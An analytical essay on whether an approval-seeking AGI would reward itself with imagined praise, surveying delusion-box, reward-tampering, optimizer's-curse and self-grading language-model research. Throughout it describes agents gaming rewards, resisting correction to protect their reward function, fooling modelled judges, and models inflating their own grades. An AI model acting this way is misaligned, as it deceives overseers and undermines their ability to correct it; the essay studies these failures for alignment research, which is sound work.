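An AGI that could imagine praise for itself might refuse to, like a person who turns down an addictive drug. That would depend on how it chose between plans. It would probably imagine praise often if it always took the plan it expected to bring the most reward, but if it considered what the people it admired would think of the plan, it might be too ashamed to carry it out.

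### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) examines a similar choice for agents that can fake what they observe. Each agent has access to a *delusion box*, a device that alters information on its way to the agent's senses. The box turns an observation oᵉ from the world into o = d(oᵉ), where d is a program that the agent can write. An AGI with such a box could turn a complaint from Rosa into a compliment.

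Ring and Orseau's agents take the action a with the highest value v(ha), which they calculate as follows:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

v(h) = w u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The history h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and ha is that history followed by action a. The term ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o next. The term u(h) is the utility of the latest moment, and w is that moment's weight. The agent considers each action, each observation that might follow, its best response to that observation, and so on into the future.

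For a reinforcement-learning agent, u is simply the reward it observes, a number from 0 to 1. The agent can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to having a working box, and r̄ the average reward it expects to earn honestly if it has one. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), since Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. Using the box is better once

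P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will start using the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box works. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

This agent fakes only its reward and still sees everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason. They also describe an agent that wants to reach a goal and one that wants to predict its observations correctly. Both would use the box too, but they would have to fake their observations of the world and could no longer see it as it is. Only an agent that wanted knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because observations it faked itself could teach it very little.

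An agent that fakes its reward may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that if something in the world could rewrite the agent's program, the agent would behave exactly like one whose only aim was to survive. It gets full reward as long as its program stays intact, so it has nothing else to work for. An AGI that rewards itself with imagined praise might likewise resist overseers who wanted to stop it from doing so.

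An agent with Approval Reward can already imagine praise without a delusion box, and it knows that it can, so P is 1 and only the size of the rewards matters. The delusion box gives the maximum reward, which honest work can't exceed, but imagined approval probably gives much less. Suppose a moment of fantasy gives a reward of 0.05 and a moment of work gives 0.3 on average. Even an agent that cares only about reward will then choose to work. It will fantasize when it expects work to give less than 0.05, perhaps because Rosa has told it that the project is hopeless.

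### Caring about the world instead of the reward

People often care about things they can't currently see. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen. He cared whether they were happy, so he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

Hibbard proposes giving an agent the same kind of motive in two steps. The agent first finds the model q₀ that best explains its history, and then calculates utility from what that model implies about the world:

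q₀ = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q)

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u_q₀(h, z)

In the first line, ρ(q) is how plausible model q was before the agent saw any evidence, and P(h | q) is how well q predicts what happened. In the second line, z is one possible history of the hidden state of the world. The agent averages the utilities of the possibilities, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a variable that keeps its value for four time steps and then resets at random. The agent earns a point each time it predicts the value correctly. If it uses its real observations, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it fakes its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it chooses not to fake them.

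This agent earns points for accuracy, whereas an AGI that wanted approval would want Rosa to *like* its report. But faking her approval would gain the AGI nothing under Hibbard's rule. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that she likes the report and considers forging a message of praise from her. Its history includes its own actions, so its model would attribute the message to the forgery and keep the estimate at 40%. Reading mostly favorable comments wouldn't raise the estimate either, because the model would account for the comments it had skipped.

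Daydreams wouldn't help such an agent, because Hibbard keeps make-believe separate from reality. He says that watching a movie updates his model of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real one. In the circuit Byrnes proposes, by contrast, a make-believe scene can trigger real reward. An AGI whose utility depended only on Rosa's actual opinion would gain nothing from picturing her smile. It would also gain nothing from keeping a promise she would never find out about, although this kind of private honesty is a main reason for wanting Approval Reward.

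Hibbard supports his claim about delusion with two examples rather than a general proof. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe, so it would lose that reason to avoid the delusion box. Programmers would also have to describe what they want the agent to care about, and a description such as "Rosa's approval" might match nothing in the agent's model, or the wrong thing.

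The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says he avoids becoming a meth addict because his world model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. He admits that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

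An agent could also be unsure what it ought to want. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes using delusion to satisfy a utility function directly from shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. An AGI that was unsure of Rosa's standards might ask about them only on Friday afternoons, when she was in a generous mood. It would never fake an answer, but it would end up with a more lenient idea of what she wanted. Hibbard told the researchers that their version of his utility functions differed in spirit from his own.

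### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent could also get reward by changing its reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a way to remove the motive for this. A standard agent at time k chooses actions to maximize

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t, and Θₜ is whatever settings the reward function will have by then. If the agent can change the settings so that everything earns full reward, this rule favors doing so. The alternative is to maximize

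Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

so that the agent judges every future state by the settings it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes it as an elegant solution and credits several earlier researchers, including Schmidhuber, Hibbard, Orseau and Ring.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The programmers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. A user will correct it if the agent walks past. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent's best strategy is to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding and then collect everything.

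An agent that uses its current reward function may have that function changed later. If it plans around such changes, it will protect its present settings, so it avoids both the tiles and the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its settings will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

Neither agent would rewrite an approval-based reward function to return the maximum. But an agent that imagines praise changes only the function's input. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call *RF-input tampering*. One of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

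Judging plans by the reward function's current settings doesn't solve this problem for Approval Reward. The reward function responds to thoughts, so the state Sₜ has to include what the AGI is thinking. Suppose the AGI considers spending tomorrow imagining Rosa's praise. Its present reward function would give that state some reward, as it will tomorrow, so R(Sₜ; Θₖ) is positive and the plan looks good.

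Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs as one way to prevent faked inputs. They warn that the reward function must then interpret those beliefs accurately, or the agent may be able to earn reward by entering states that the function misreads. A circuit that responds to an imagined compliment somewhat as it would to a real one arguably misreads a thought in this way.

### Putting the judge inside the agent

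Abram Demski made a distinction in 2018 that comes closer to the case of approval. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes summarizes it as two problems:

- **The easy problem of wireheading** is that an agent built to maximize the output of a utility function will edit the function. The solution is to judge plans by the present, unedited function, which usually gives a low score to the plan of editing it.
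- **The hard problem of wireheading** is that an agent built to maximize a person's evaluation will deceive or manipulate the person. The proposed solution is to have the present person judge the plans. Someone who hasn't been brainwashed will usually object to a plan to brainwash them.

The solution to the hard problem comes from Paul Christiano's idea of "approval-directed agents", which do only what their supervisors would want. A real supervisor couldn't judge every plan, because, as Byrnes points out, even one person going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. The agent therefore needs an internal, learned substitute for the supervisor, which may be wrong about the real person.

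Byrnes thinks that people already carry substitutes like this. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who is honest, and would love to have his approval, which he could get by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. If the trick worked, the real Hugh would later be impressed. But Alex has to think about the trick before he can try it, and thinking about it makes him imagine Hugh being appalled. The plan immediately feels bad, so Alex is less likely to carry it out.

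The timing of Alex's reward protects Hugh, because the reward responds to the plan as Alex considers it, before the plan can change anyone's mind. Byrnes adds that other motives can outweigh imagined Hugh's reaction, so Alex might still trick Hugh if enough money were at stake.

One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that Hugh would turn against Alex if he discovered the trick. Fear of discovery is probably part of why people are honest with their friends. But Byrnes claims that Alex would hold back even if he were extremely confident of getting away with it, and most readers can think of someone like that. The difference matters for self-generated approval because nobody is likely to catch Alex daydreaming, so fear of discovery alone would not stop him from imagining praise.

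### Whether Hugh would object to a softer Hugh

Alex could leave the real Hugh alone and change the Hugh he imagines. Suppose Alex has just lied and feels ashamed. He considers imagining a more relaxed Hugh, who laughs and says everyone lies now and then. Byrnes doesn't discuss this plan, but his account suggests how it might turn out.

If Alex sees the plan as a way to fool himself about Hugh, the present Hugh should object, since someone who prizes honesty will probably despise self-deception too. Alex then feels worse for having thought of the plan and drops it. This is the most favorable case for Approval Reward, because the wish for approval itself stops Alex from faking it.

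The objection depends on what Hugh cares about. Many honest people think it is wrong to lie to others but have no opinion about daydreams. If Alex admires Hugh for his courage or his cooking, the imagined Hugh might not mind. Designers could hope to give an AGI an approver who cares about self-deception, but that person would have to actually care about it, and the AGI would have to learn that they do.

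An approver might even want the agent to imagine a gentler reaction from them. Friends often tell each other to stop being so hard on themselves. If Alex torments himself over trivial mistakes, a kind and sensible Hugh would want him to do this, and Alex could be proud of learning how. This may be good for Alex, but an AGI might persuade itself that it needed the same kindness after a serious mistake.

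Alex may also not notice that he is changing anything. He might think, "Hugh would understand, given the week I've had." That feels like a prediction about Hugh, so he has no plan for Hugh to judge. The prediction could be right, since people make allowances for their friends.

An AGI might describe the plan to itself in terms that provoke no reaction. Byrnes mentions a related difficulty with plans that a supervisor can't understand. His made-up example is a proposal to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". An imagined Rosa would understand "I'll pretend you liked it", but she might have no opinion about a technical adjustment to the AGI's model of conversations, even if it made her nicer.

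The change could also come in small steps. Suppose Hugh's strictness starts at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and at each level he would accept a version of himself one point softer. He would reject a jump from 10 to 0, but he would accept each of ten smaller steps that together left him with no standards. An agent that planned around future changes, like the one that went on collecting rocks, could see where the steps led and refuse the first. It might also refuse when the real Rosa tried to correct its model of her. An agent that ignored future changes would accept her corrections and have no motive to soften the model deliberately, but it would also have no motive to prevent accidental softening.

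Everitt and colleagues' results can't settle which of these an approval-seeking AGI would resemble, because they assume that the reward for a future moment doesn't depend on the reward function's settings at that moment. Approval Reward breaks this assumption because people care what kind of person they will become. Alex may be ashamed to picture himself as a man who no longer minds lying, even if that man would be happy. This gives him another reason to keep Hugh strict. If Hugh admired people who went easy on themselves, Alex would instead have a reason to make Hugh less strict.

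### An example with numbers

Suppose an AGI has one afternoon and can either do some real work or have ten fantasies about being praised. The work has a 60% chance of earning real approval worth 10, and the effort costs 2, so it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 on average. The first fantasy is worth 1. (All the numbers are invented.)

| How the AGI scores the plans | Real work | Ten fantasies | Choice |
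|---|---|---|---|
| By total reward, if every fantasy pays 1 | 4 | 10 | Fantasies |
| By total reward, if each fantasy pays half as much as the last | 4 | About 2 | Work |
| By what its present strict approver thinks of each plan | 4 | −3 | Work |

In the top row, imagined approval gives the larger total reward because the AGI can repeat it so often. One fantasy is worth much less than real approval, but five are worth more than the work. Making imagined approval fainter would help only if it became so faint that all the repetitions together were worth less than the work.

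In the middle row, the AGI chooses the work because the fantasies fade, but it still likes fantasies as much as ever and chooses them whenever they give more reward. If each fantasy kept more than about 77% of the value of the one before, ten of them would again be worth more than the work. The AGI would also prefer fantasies if the chance of real approval fell below 40%, since the work would then be worth less than 2. Such an agent would be most likely to give up on difficult projects, where people may need it most.

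The bottom row shows Alex's protection. The rough formula for Approval Reward multiplies a friend setting of 1, an arousal of 3 and a feeling of −1 to give −3. Even if the AGI knows that the fantasies would bring a total reward of 10, it rejects them because it scores the plan by the disapproval it feels now.

That protection has limits too. If the AGI were also curious how the imagined scenes would turn out, and satisfying that curiosity was worth 8, the fantasies would score 5 and outscore the work. If it had already replaced its strict approver with one who enjoyed the fantasies, the −3 would become positive. The protection also depends on the AGI scoring the plan before acting on it.

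### Habits that form without a plan

Imagined praise is harder to refuse in advance than an addictive drug. A drug can't affect people until they take it, so they can refuse it without learning how good it feels. But by the time an agent has pictured praise clearly enough to consider whether it should, it has already had a little of the reward. People drift into daydreams in a similar way. They rarely decide to spend an afternoon daydreaming, but one pleasant thought leads to another.

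The learning rule from the earlier daydreaming example, V ← V + η(r − V), shows how a habit could start. Suppose each fantasy gives a reward of 1, the learning rate η is 0.3, and the AGI starts with no interest in fantasies, so V = 0. Continuing with dull work is worth 0.4 at any given moment. A stray daydream raises V to 0.3, and another raises it to 0.51. From then on, the AGI prefers a moment of daydreaming to returning to work, even though it has never compared a whole afternoon of each.

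Imagined Hugh could still interrupt a daydream, making the moment worth −3 instead of 1. If this happens in more than one daydream out of four, the average is negative and the habit dies out, even if he doesn't interrupt every daydream. But the AGI will also learn that thinking of Hugh spoils its daydreams, and it may get better at keeping him out of them, as people do with their critics.

The same learning could change Hugh, because he is part of the world model. Whatever makes him seem more lenient makes him less likely to object next time. Everitt and colleagues give a simplified example of how fragile such an arrangement can be. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaced the first, a reward function trained on the first would reward the opposite of what it did before, although nothing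 in the world had changed. They point out that ordinary further training can change a predictive model even if the agent doesn't tamper with it.

A planning agent can therefore sincerely oppose self-generated approval and still acquire the habit. If it notices, it can plan to stop, and imagined Hugh would presumably approve of that plan. People who can't stop daydreaming often make such plans, but the plans don't always work.

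### Agents that can edit themselves

The commenter on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* who said people can't edit their own minds also said that other people are hard to fool. Fake billionaires, for example, usually get caught and end up with less approval than they started with. The commenter asked whether an AGI might escape both limits by modifying itself or finding clever ways to fool people.

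People can already alter their minds crudely with drugs, and most turn down the addictive ones, so being unable to edit their minds is probably not the main thing that protects them. An AGI that could rewrite its model of Rosa might also choose not to, for the same reason that Alex won't trick Hugh.

People can also change their inner judge without special access to their brains. The commenter who replied from experience had replaced "the abstract-person-which-would-do-the-approving" with a fictional character they had chosen. They had been "pathologically selfless" and now felt proud of doing things that benefited themselves. They also reported that the deaths of loved ones had hardly affected them since. They called the result a mess, though not a failure. This is one person's account of their own mind, and they may be wrong about the cause. If it is accurate, their old approver either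 allowed the change or couldn't prevent it.

Self-editing would still make an AGI's lapses more serious, because an AGI that gave in once might make the change permanent, while a person who loses an evening to a fantasy can resist the next day. Suppose an AGI had 1,000 opportunities a day to make its imagined Rosa kinder and resisted each one with a probability of 99.9%. If the opportunities were independent, it would have about a 63% chance of giving in at least once on the first day.

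The outcome would also depend on what the AGI wanted when it gained the ability to edit itself. Byrnes notes that a planning agent has reason to preserve its current *desires*, which can differ from its current reward function. An agent that already wants reward for its own sake will protect that desire and rewrite the reward function to return infinity. So an AGI that still cared about Rosa's real opinion might edit itself to keep caring, while one already attached to imagined praise might edit itself so that nobody could take the praise away.

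An AGI that could copy itself could also seek approval from its copies. A commenter on the Alex post asked what would happen if an AI came to seek their approval instead of people's. The copies' praise would be real, and the AGI's model of them could be perfectly accurate, but its values might drift along with the group's.

### Pride now and praise later

When the first commenter raised these worries, Byrnes said they overlapped with some of his own and pointed to a footnote in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*. The main text argues that people accept changes in their desires because their friends and idols would admire an open mind. The footnote calls this true only "to a first approximation".

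One complication is that the people you admire affect which desires you are proud of, and those desires affect whom you admire next. Byrnes thinks this loop can mildly lock desires in. For Alex, it might keep Hugh strict, because an honest man will keep admiring honest people. If Alex had switched to a softer Hugh, the loop might keep that Hugh lenient in the same way.

The other complication is that Approval Reward produces two motives. Alex feels proud of what he is doing right now, and he also wants to meet and impress a real person someday. Wanting future praise gives him a reason to protect his desires from change, since he is more likely to get the praise if he keeps wanting it, while present pride gives him little reason to do so. Byrnes says the desire for future praise also brings back the other usual dangers of an agent that cares about future outcomes, such as seeking power.

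Pride in the present makes Alex reject the plan to trick Hugh, but imagined praise can satisfy that same motive. This makes self-generated approval harder to fix. An AGI that wanted real people to praise it in the future would not be satisfied with a daydream, but strengthening that motive would also give it more reason to deceive or control people, which could do far more harm than daydreaming.

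Byrnes ends the post about Alex and Hugh by saying he doesn't know whether the comparison leads to a safe design for AGI.

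## Plans that exploit errors in the modelled approver

An AGI might end up with approval that nobody would really give, even if it never daydreams about praise or makes excuses for itself. Suppose it only wants to find the plan that Rosa would like best. She can't look at every plan, so the AGI tries them out on its model of her, which underrates some plans and overrates others. The AGI will tend to pass over the underrated plans, but it may well pick an overrated one. Part of the approval it then gets is self-generated, though unintentionally.

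In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes estimates that a learned substitute for a human supervisor would probably have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans. Even if it badly overrated only one plan in a million, a trillion evaluations would include a million such errors.

### Why searching finds mistakes

Let M be how much the real Rosa would like a plan, and let E be the error in the AGI's model of her. The approval that the AGI expects is then

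A = M + E

Suppose that M and E are independent and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the AGI looks at a single plan, the average error is zero. If it looks at *n* plans and picks the one with the highest A, the winner will usually be a better plan than most, but it will usually also have a flattering error. Merit and error vary equally here, so on average each supplies half of the winner's rating:

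average overrating = mₙ / √2

Here mₙ is the average size of the largest of *n* random draws from the bell curve. It is about 1.5 for ten draws and 4.4 for 100,000.

The model could also make a different kind of mistake. Suppose it is exactly right about nearly every plan, but one plan in 10,000 contains something that makes it give a rating of 10, whatever the plan's merit. The table shows the average results for both cases. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

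| Plans considered | Ordinary errors: rating of the chosen plan | Ordinary errors: true merit | Rare large errors: rating of the chosen plan | Rare large errors: true merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary errors, the more plans the AGI searches, the more it overrates the one it chooses, but the chosen plan also gets better. Rosa will approve of it less than the AGI predicted, but she is still better off than if the AGI had searched less. With rare large errors, more searching improves the choice at first and then makes it much worse. At 100,000 plans, the AGI almost always picks a flawed plan, and these are no better on average than a plan chosen at random. The AGI's rating of its chosen plan keeps rising throughout,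 so it can't detect the problem unless it asks the real Rosa.

This effect is known as the *optimizer's curse*. The usual remedy is to distrust high ratings. With the ordinary errors above, halving every rating would make the AGI's expectations accurate, but the same plan would still rank first. To choose better, the AGI would have to know which ratings were least reliable, and it could be wrong about that too.

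Judging plans by the AGI's current values stops Alex from tricking Hugh, but it doesn't prevent plans that exploit errors in the modelled approver, because those errors are in the current model.

### Turner's two children

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in two essays in 2022 (the first with Garrett Baker) that nobody should build an agent whose goal is to get a high evaluation. He imagines a mother whose son is goofing off at school. She can choose what he will care about. If she makes him want to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, he becomes what Turner calls *evaluation-child*. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, he becomes *value-child*.

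At first both boys study. But evaluation-child scores his plans with a model of his mother, and as he gets smarter he learns more about what raises the score. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model gives slightly higher scores to plans that keep him near the teacher, and he starts spending less time on his work. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that some strange scribbles on a blackboard made the model return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, while value-child would have no reason to look for them.

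Evaluation-child doesn't have to deceive his mother or change his model of her, and she doesn't even have to exist. Turner points out that an agent could have the same problem if it scored its plans by what Albert Einstein would think of them.

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent wants a high score, not the good result that the score was supposed to measure.
2. Any judge that people can build will greatly overrate some plans.
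3. A very capable agent will search widely enough to find those plans.

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that can withstand an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the judge is somewhat smarter than the agent. He expects the same problem with simple goals such as planting flowers, so giving the AGI an approver with simpler tastes wouldn't solve it. Approval-directed agents are among the designs he would give up. He grants that the danger is small when such an agent picks from a short list of actions, but thinks it returns once an action can be three paragraphs of English.

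An AGI with Approval Reward would differ somewhat from both children. Turner objects to agents that aim for a high score, but not to using scores as rewards in training, since an agent trained that way may come to care about the work itself. Alex might similarly come to care about honesty for its own sake because imagined Hugh approved of it. But Alex would keep getting reward from his model of Hugh for the rest of his life, and whenever the model overrated a thought, learning would strengthen that thought. So he could start out like value-child and gradually pick up habits that imagined Hugh approves of but the real Hugh would not.

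One critic told Turner that value-child could be fooled as well. The boy might read about brain surgery, conclude it would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate on him. Turner agreed that the boy could make this mistake, but said the boy wouldn't be *looking* for plans that fooled him. The calculation above gives the critic some support, because it works the same way whatever M measures. A value-child who compared 100,000 plans by how hard he expected to work would also tend to pick an overrated one.

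The children differ more in how they would react to finding the mistake. Value-child would drop the surgery as soon as he learned it would kill him, but evaluation-child could know exactly why the scribbles score ten million and still want to write them. Similarly, an AGI that wanted Rosa's real approval would be glad to learn where its model of her was wrong, while one that wanted only the modelled approval would have no reason to care.

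Turner also thinks that one desire can lead an agent to frame a plan so that it misleadingly appeals to another desire. Someone who wants a golden laptop may dwell on how buying it would help the economy, because that appeals to their wish to do good. An AGI that wanted to finish a job early might tell its imagined Rosa that a shortcut would save her time. Turner expects agents to stop doing this once they are smart enough, but he offers no evidence.

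### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest reply is that an agent can consider fewer plans. In the table, an AGI that considers ten plans loses almost nothing to the rare large errors. Turner makes a similar point about people. If he chooses between three research projects in a bad mood, he may choose the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be a disaster.

Some people answer that an AGI with a limited search would lose to one that considered everything, but Turner thinks an exhaustive search wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its judgment against misleading plans it found itself. A harder problem is that learning is also a kind of search. An AGI might consider only ten plans at a time, but if it repeated whatever its imagined Rosa liked, years of small adjustments could lead it to the same flaws.

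The AGI could also pick at random from the top 1% of plans instead of always choosing the best one. In the case with rare large errors, flawed plans are one in 10,000 of all plans, so they are one in 100 of the top 1%. The average merit of the AGI's choice would be about 2.6, and would stay there even if it considered a million plans. Turner doubts this approach because of where the plans come from. If the AGI had already learned to write plans that scored highly under its model, one plan in 100 might be flawed, and flawed plans would then fill the whole top 1%.

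Another option is an approver who dislikes strange plans. Rosa would probably object to a plan that began with scribbles on a blackboard, and an accurate model of her would too. If her suspicion caught 99% of the flawed plans, the AGI could consider 100 times as many plans before as many flawed ones got through. But those that got through would look normal, like spending a little more time near the gym teacher. Rosa would also reject some good ideas because they were new. Turner adds that a check for suspicious plans is also part of the evaluation and will have errors of its own.

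A commenter on the post about Alex and Hugh suggested rewarding an AI for explanations that its simulated human could understand. A good new idea might then be approved if the AI could explain it in familiar terms. But the AI would use the same model to judge whether the human understood, so it might learn to write explanations that only seemed clear.

Designers could try to make the approver smarter as the agent got smarter. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, so the approver might keep up. Turner replies that checking stops being easy when the inventor knows how you check and designs the plan to pass. An AGI would know a lot about how its own model of Rosa worked.

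### An agent that trained inside its own simulation

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent that ran into this problem. The agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game *Doom*, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a network to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. They then used only this network's simulation of the game to train the part of the agent that chose its moves, and tested the agent in the real game.

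In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulation more random and averaged the agent's scores over 100 real games at each setting:

| Randomness setting | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
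|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulation had learned nothing useful. Adding randomness to the simulation made the tricks unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the simulation too hard to learn from.

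The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At that setting the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent didn't need a trick and failed because its practice had been too easy. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, since the agent had to find the moves that made them vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story as an example of the general risk that an agent trained in a learned simulation will adapt to the quirks of a neural network.

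A brain-like AGI's model of Rosa would also be learned and imperfect. Ha and Schmidhuber think the tricks were easier to find because the agent had access to the simulation's hidden internal state. An AGI might have similarly close access to its own model of Rosa. But the simulation didn't model anyone's opinions. The researchers also trained it only once, on random play, and never corrected it, whereas an AGI that worked with Rosa every day would keep getting new evidence about her.

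The experiment also suggests that, as a precaution, an AGI could imagine Rosa in several moods, such as tired, busy or suspicious, and prefer plans that please most of these versions of her. This would help with flaws that affect only some versions, but not with a mistake they all share.

### Language models that reward themselves

Researchers have also let language models supply their own rewards. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models did single-digit arithmetic, decided whether film reviews were positive, and summarized news stories in one sentence. There were three versions of the training:

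- **Control:** the reward was an outside score for the answer.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its grades rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the outside score was about 0.05. In the control version, the outside score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting the average outside score from the average grade. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't. The models already overrated their summaries without this reward, and the reward made the problem much worse. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward.

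Some of the gap for summaries may come from ROUGE, the outside score. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. A model that gave such a summary a high grade wouldn't necessarily be wrong. This matters less when comparing the honest and selfgrade versions, since both used ROUGE.

Africa and Ting also prove that an agent in this position should always inflate its grade, because honest work earns less than the top grade and the agent loses nothing later by taking the top grade now. Similarly, Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent would use a delusion box that it knew worked.

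An AGI with Approval Reward could not inflate its reward as easily as Llama did. Llama only had to write a high number, while the AGI would need a thought that its reward function registered as approval. Llama's grade also wasn't a simulation of anyone's opinion. The comparison between tasks is more useful, because it suggests that self-reward inflates most where quality is hard to judge, as it often is with another person's feelings. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic while getting about 75% of the answers right. An AGI might similarly do decent work and still believe that people admired it far more than they did.

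A less obvious kind of self-reward can be useful for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. The most common answer is often right, so the model improved without being given any correct answers. At its best, its accuracy on new problems was about double its accuracy before training. On two of the three training sets, this matched the best result from training with correct answers.

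On the third set, which had about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, so all 32 answers agreed. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes a model towards the answer it is already most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

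The rise and fall resemble the last column of the first table, where searching helps until it finds the flaws. The collapse took time to appear, so a short test of an approval-seeking AGI might show only the rise. But agreement among 32 answers from one model is closer to an AGI asking its own copies what they think than to another person's opinion.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. They could stop training early based on accuracy on a few problems with known answers, train on only the easiest third of the problems, or take the most common answers from the original model and never update them. The last method worked about as well as updating the answers and was much more stable. For an AGI, this would be like keeping an old model of Rosa as the judge. The agent's own changes couldn't make the judge more lenient, but the judge would keep all its old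 mistakes about Rosa.

Self-reward works for only some models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models from the Qwen and Llama families for giving their own most common answer. Only the models with extra mathematical training kept improving. A general Qwen model improved at science problems for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged. Rewarding models for confidence in their answers failed in every case.

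Rewarding the most common answer began to help one of the Llama models after Rahman and colleagues trained it on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematics and then on worked solutions. An AGI that understood Rosa well from the start might likewise get more use out of its imagined Rosa before its errors about her took over, though mathematical skill is very different from understanding a person. Newer methods also monitor training for signs of collapse. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they make a model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

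### Simulated people as judges

The experiments closest to an imagined approver use one language model to play or judge a person while another learns from its reactions. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models that wrote conversation for a small judge model and learned to write very long replies, repeat what had just been said, agree too much and ask pointless questions. When the researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the models found others. An AGI whose imagined Rosa disliked a list of known tricks might also find new ones.

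The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude-4.5-Opus, so a better model of a person may be harder to fool. But the researchers trained the models only against the small judge, because training against the stronger one cost too much. With practice, the models might have learned to fool the stronger judge as well.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated people may be too agreeable and go along with an assistant's errors, so the assistant learns to win their approval instead of doing the task properly. It proposes training them to behave more like real users. An AGI's imagined Rosa could have the same fault if the real Rosa was usually too polite to complain.

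Keeping the judge up to date seems to help. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), researchers trained a model to play a user and rewarded it for sounding natural. With a judge trained only once, the model's conversations became easier to tell apart from real ones. Retraining the judge during the model's training prevented this. Even so, their simulator, UserLM-2.0, closed only about half the gap between the best earlier simulator and real users.

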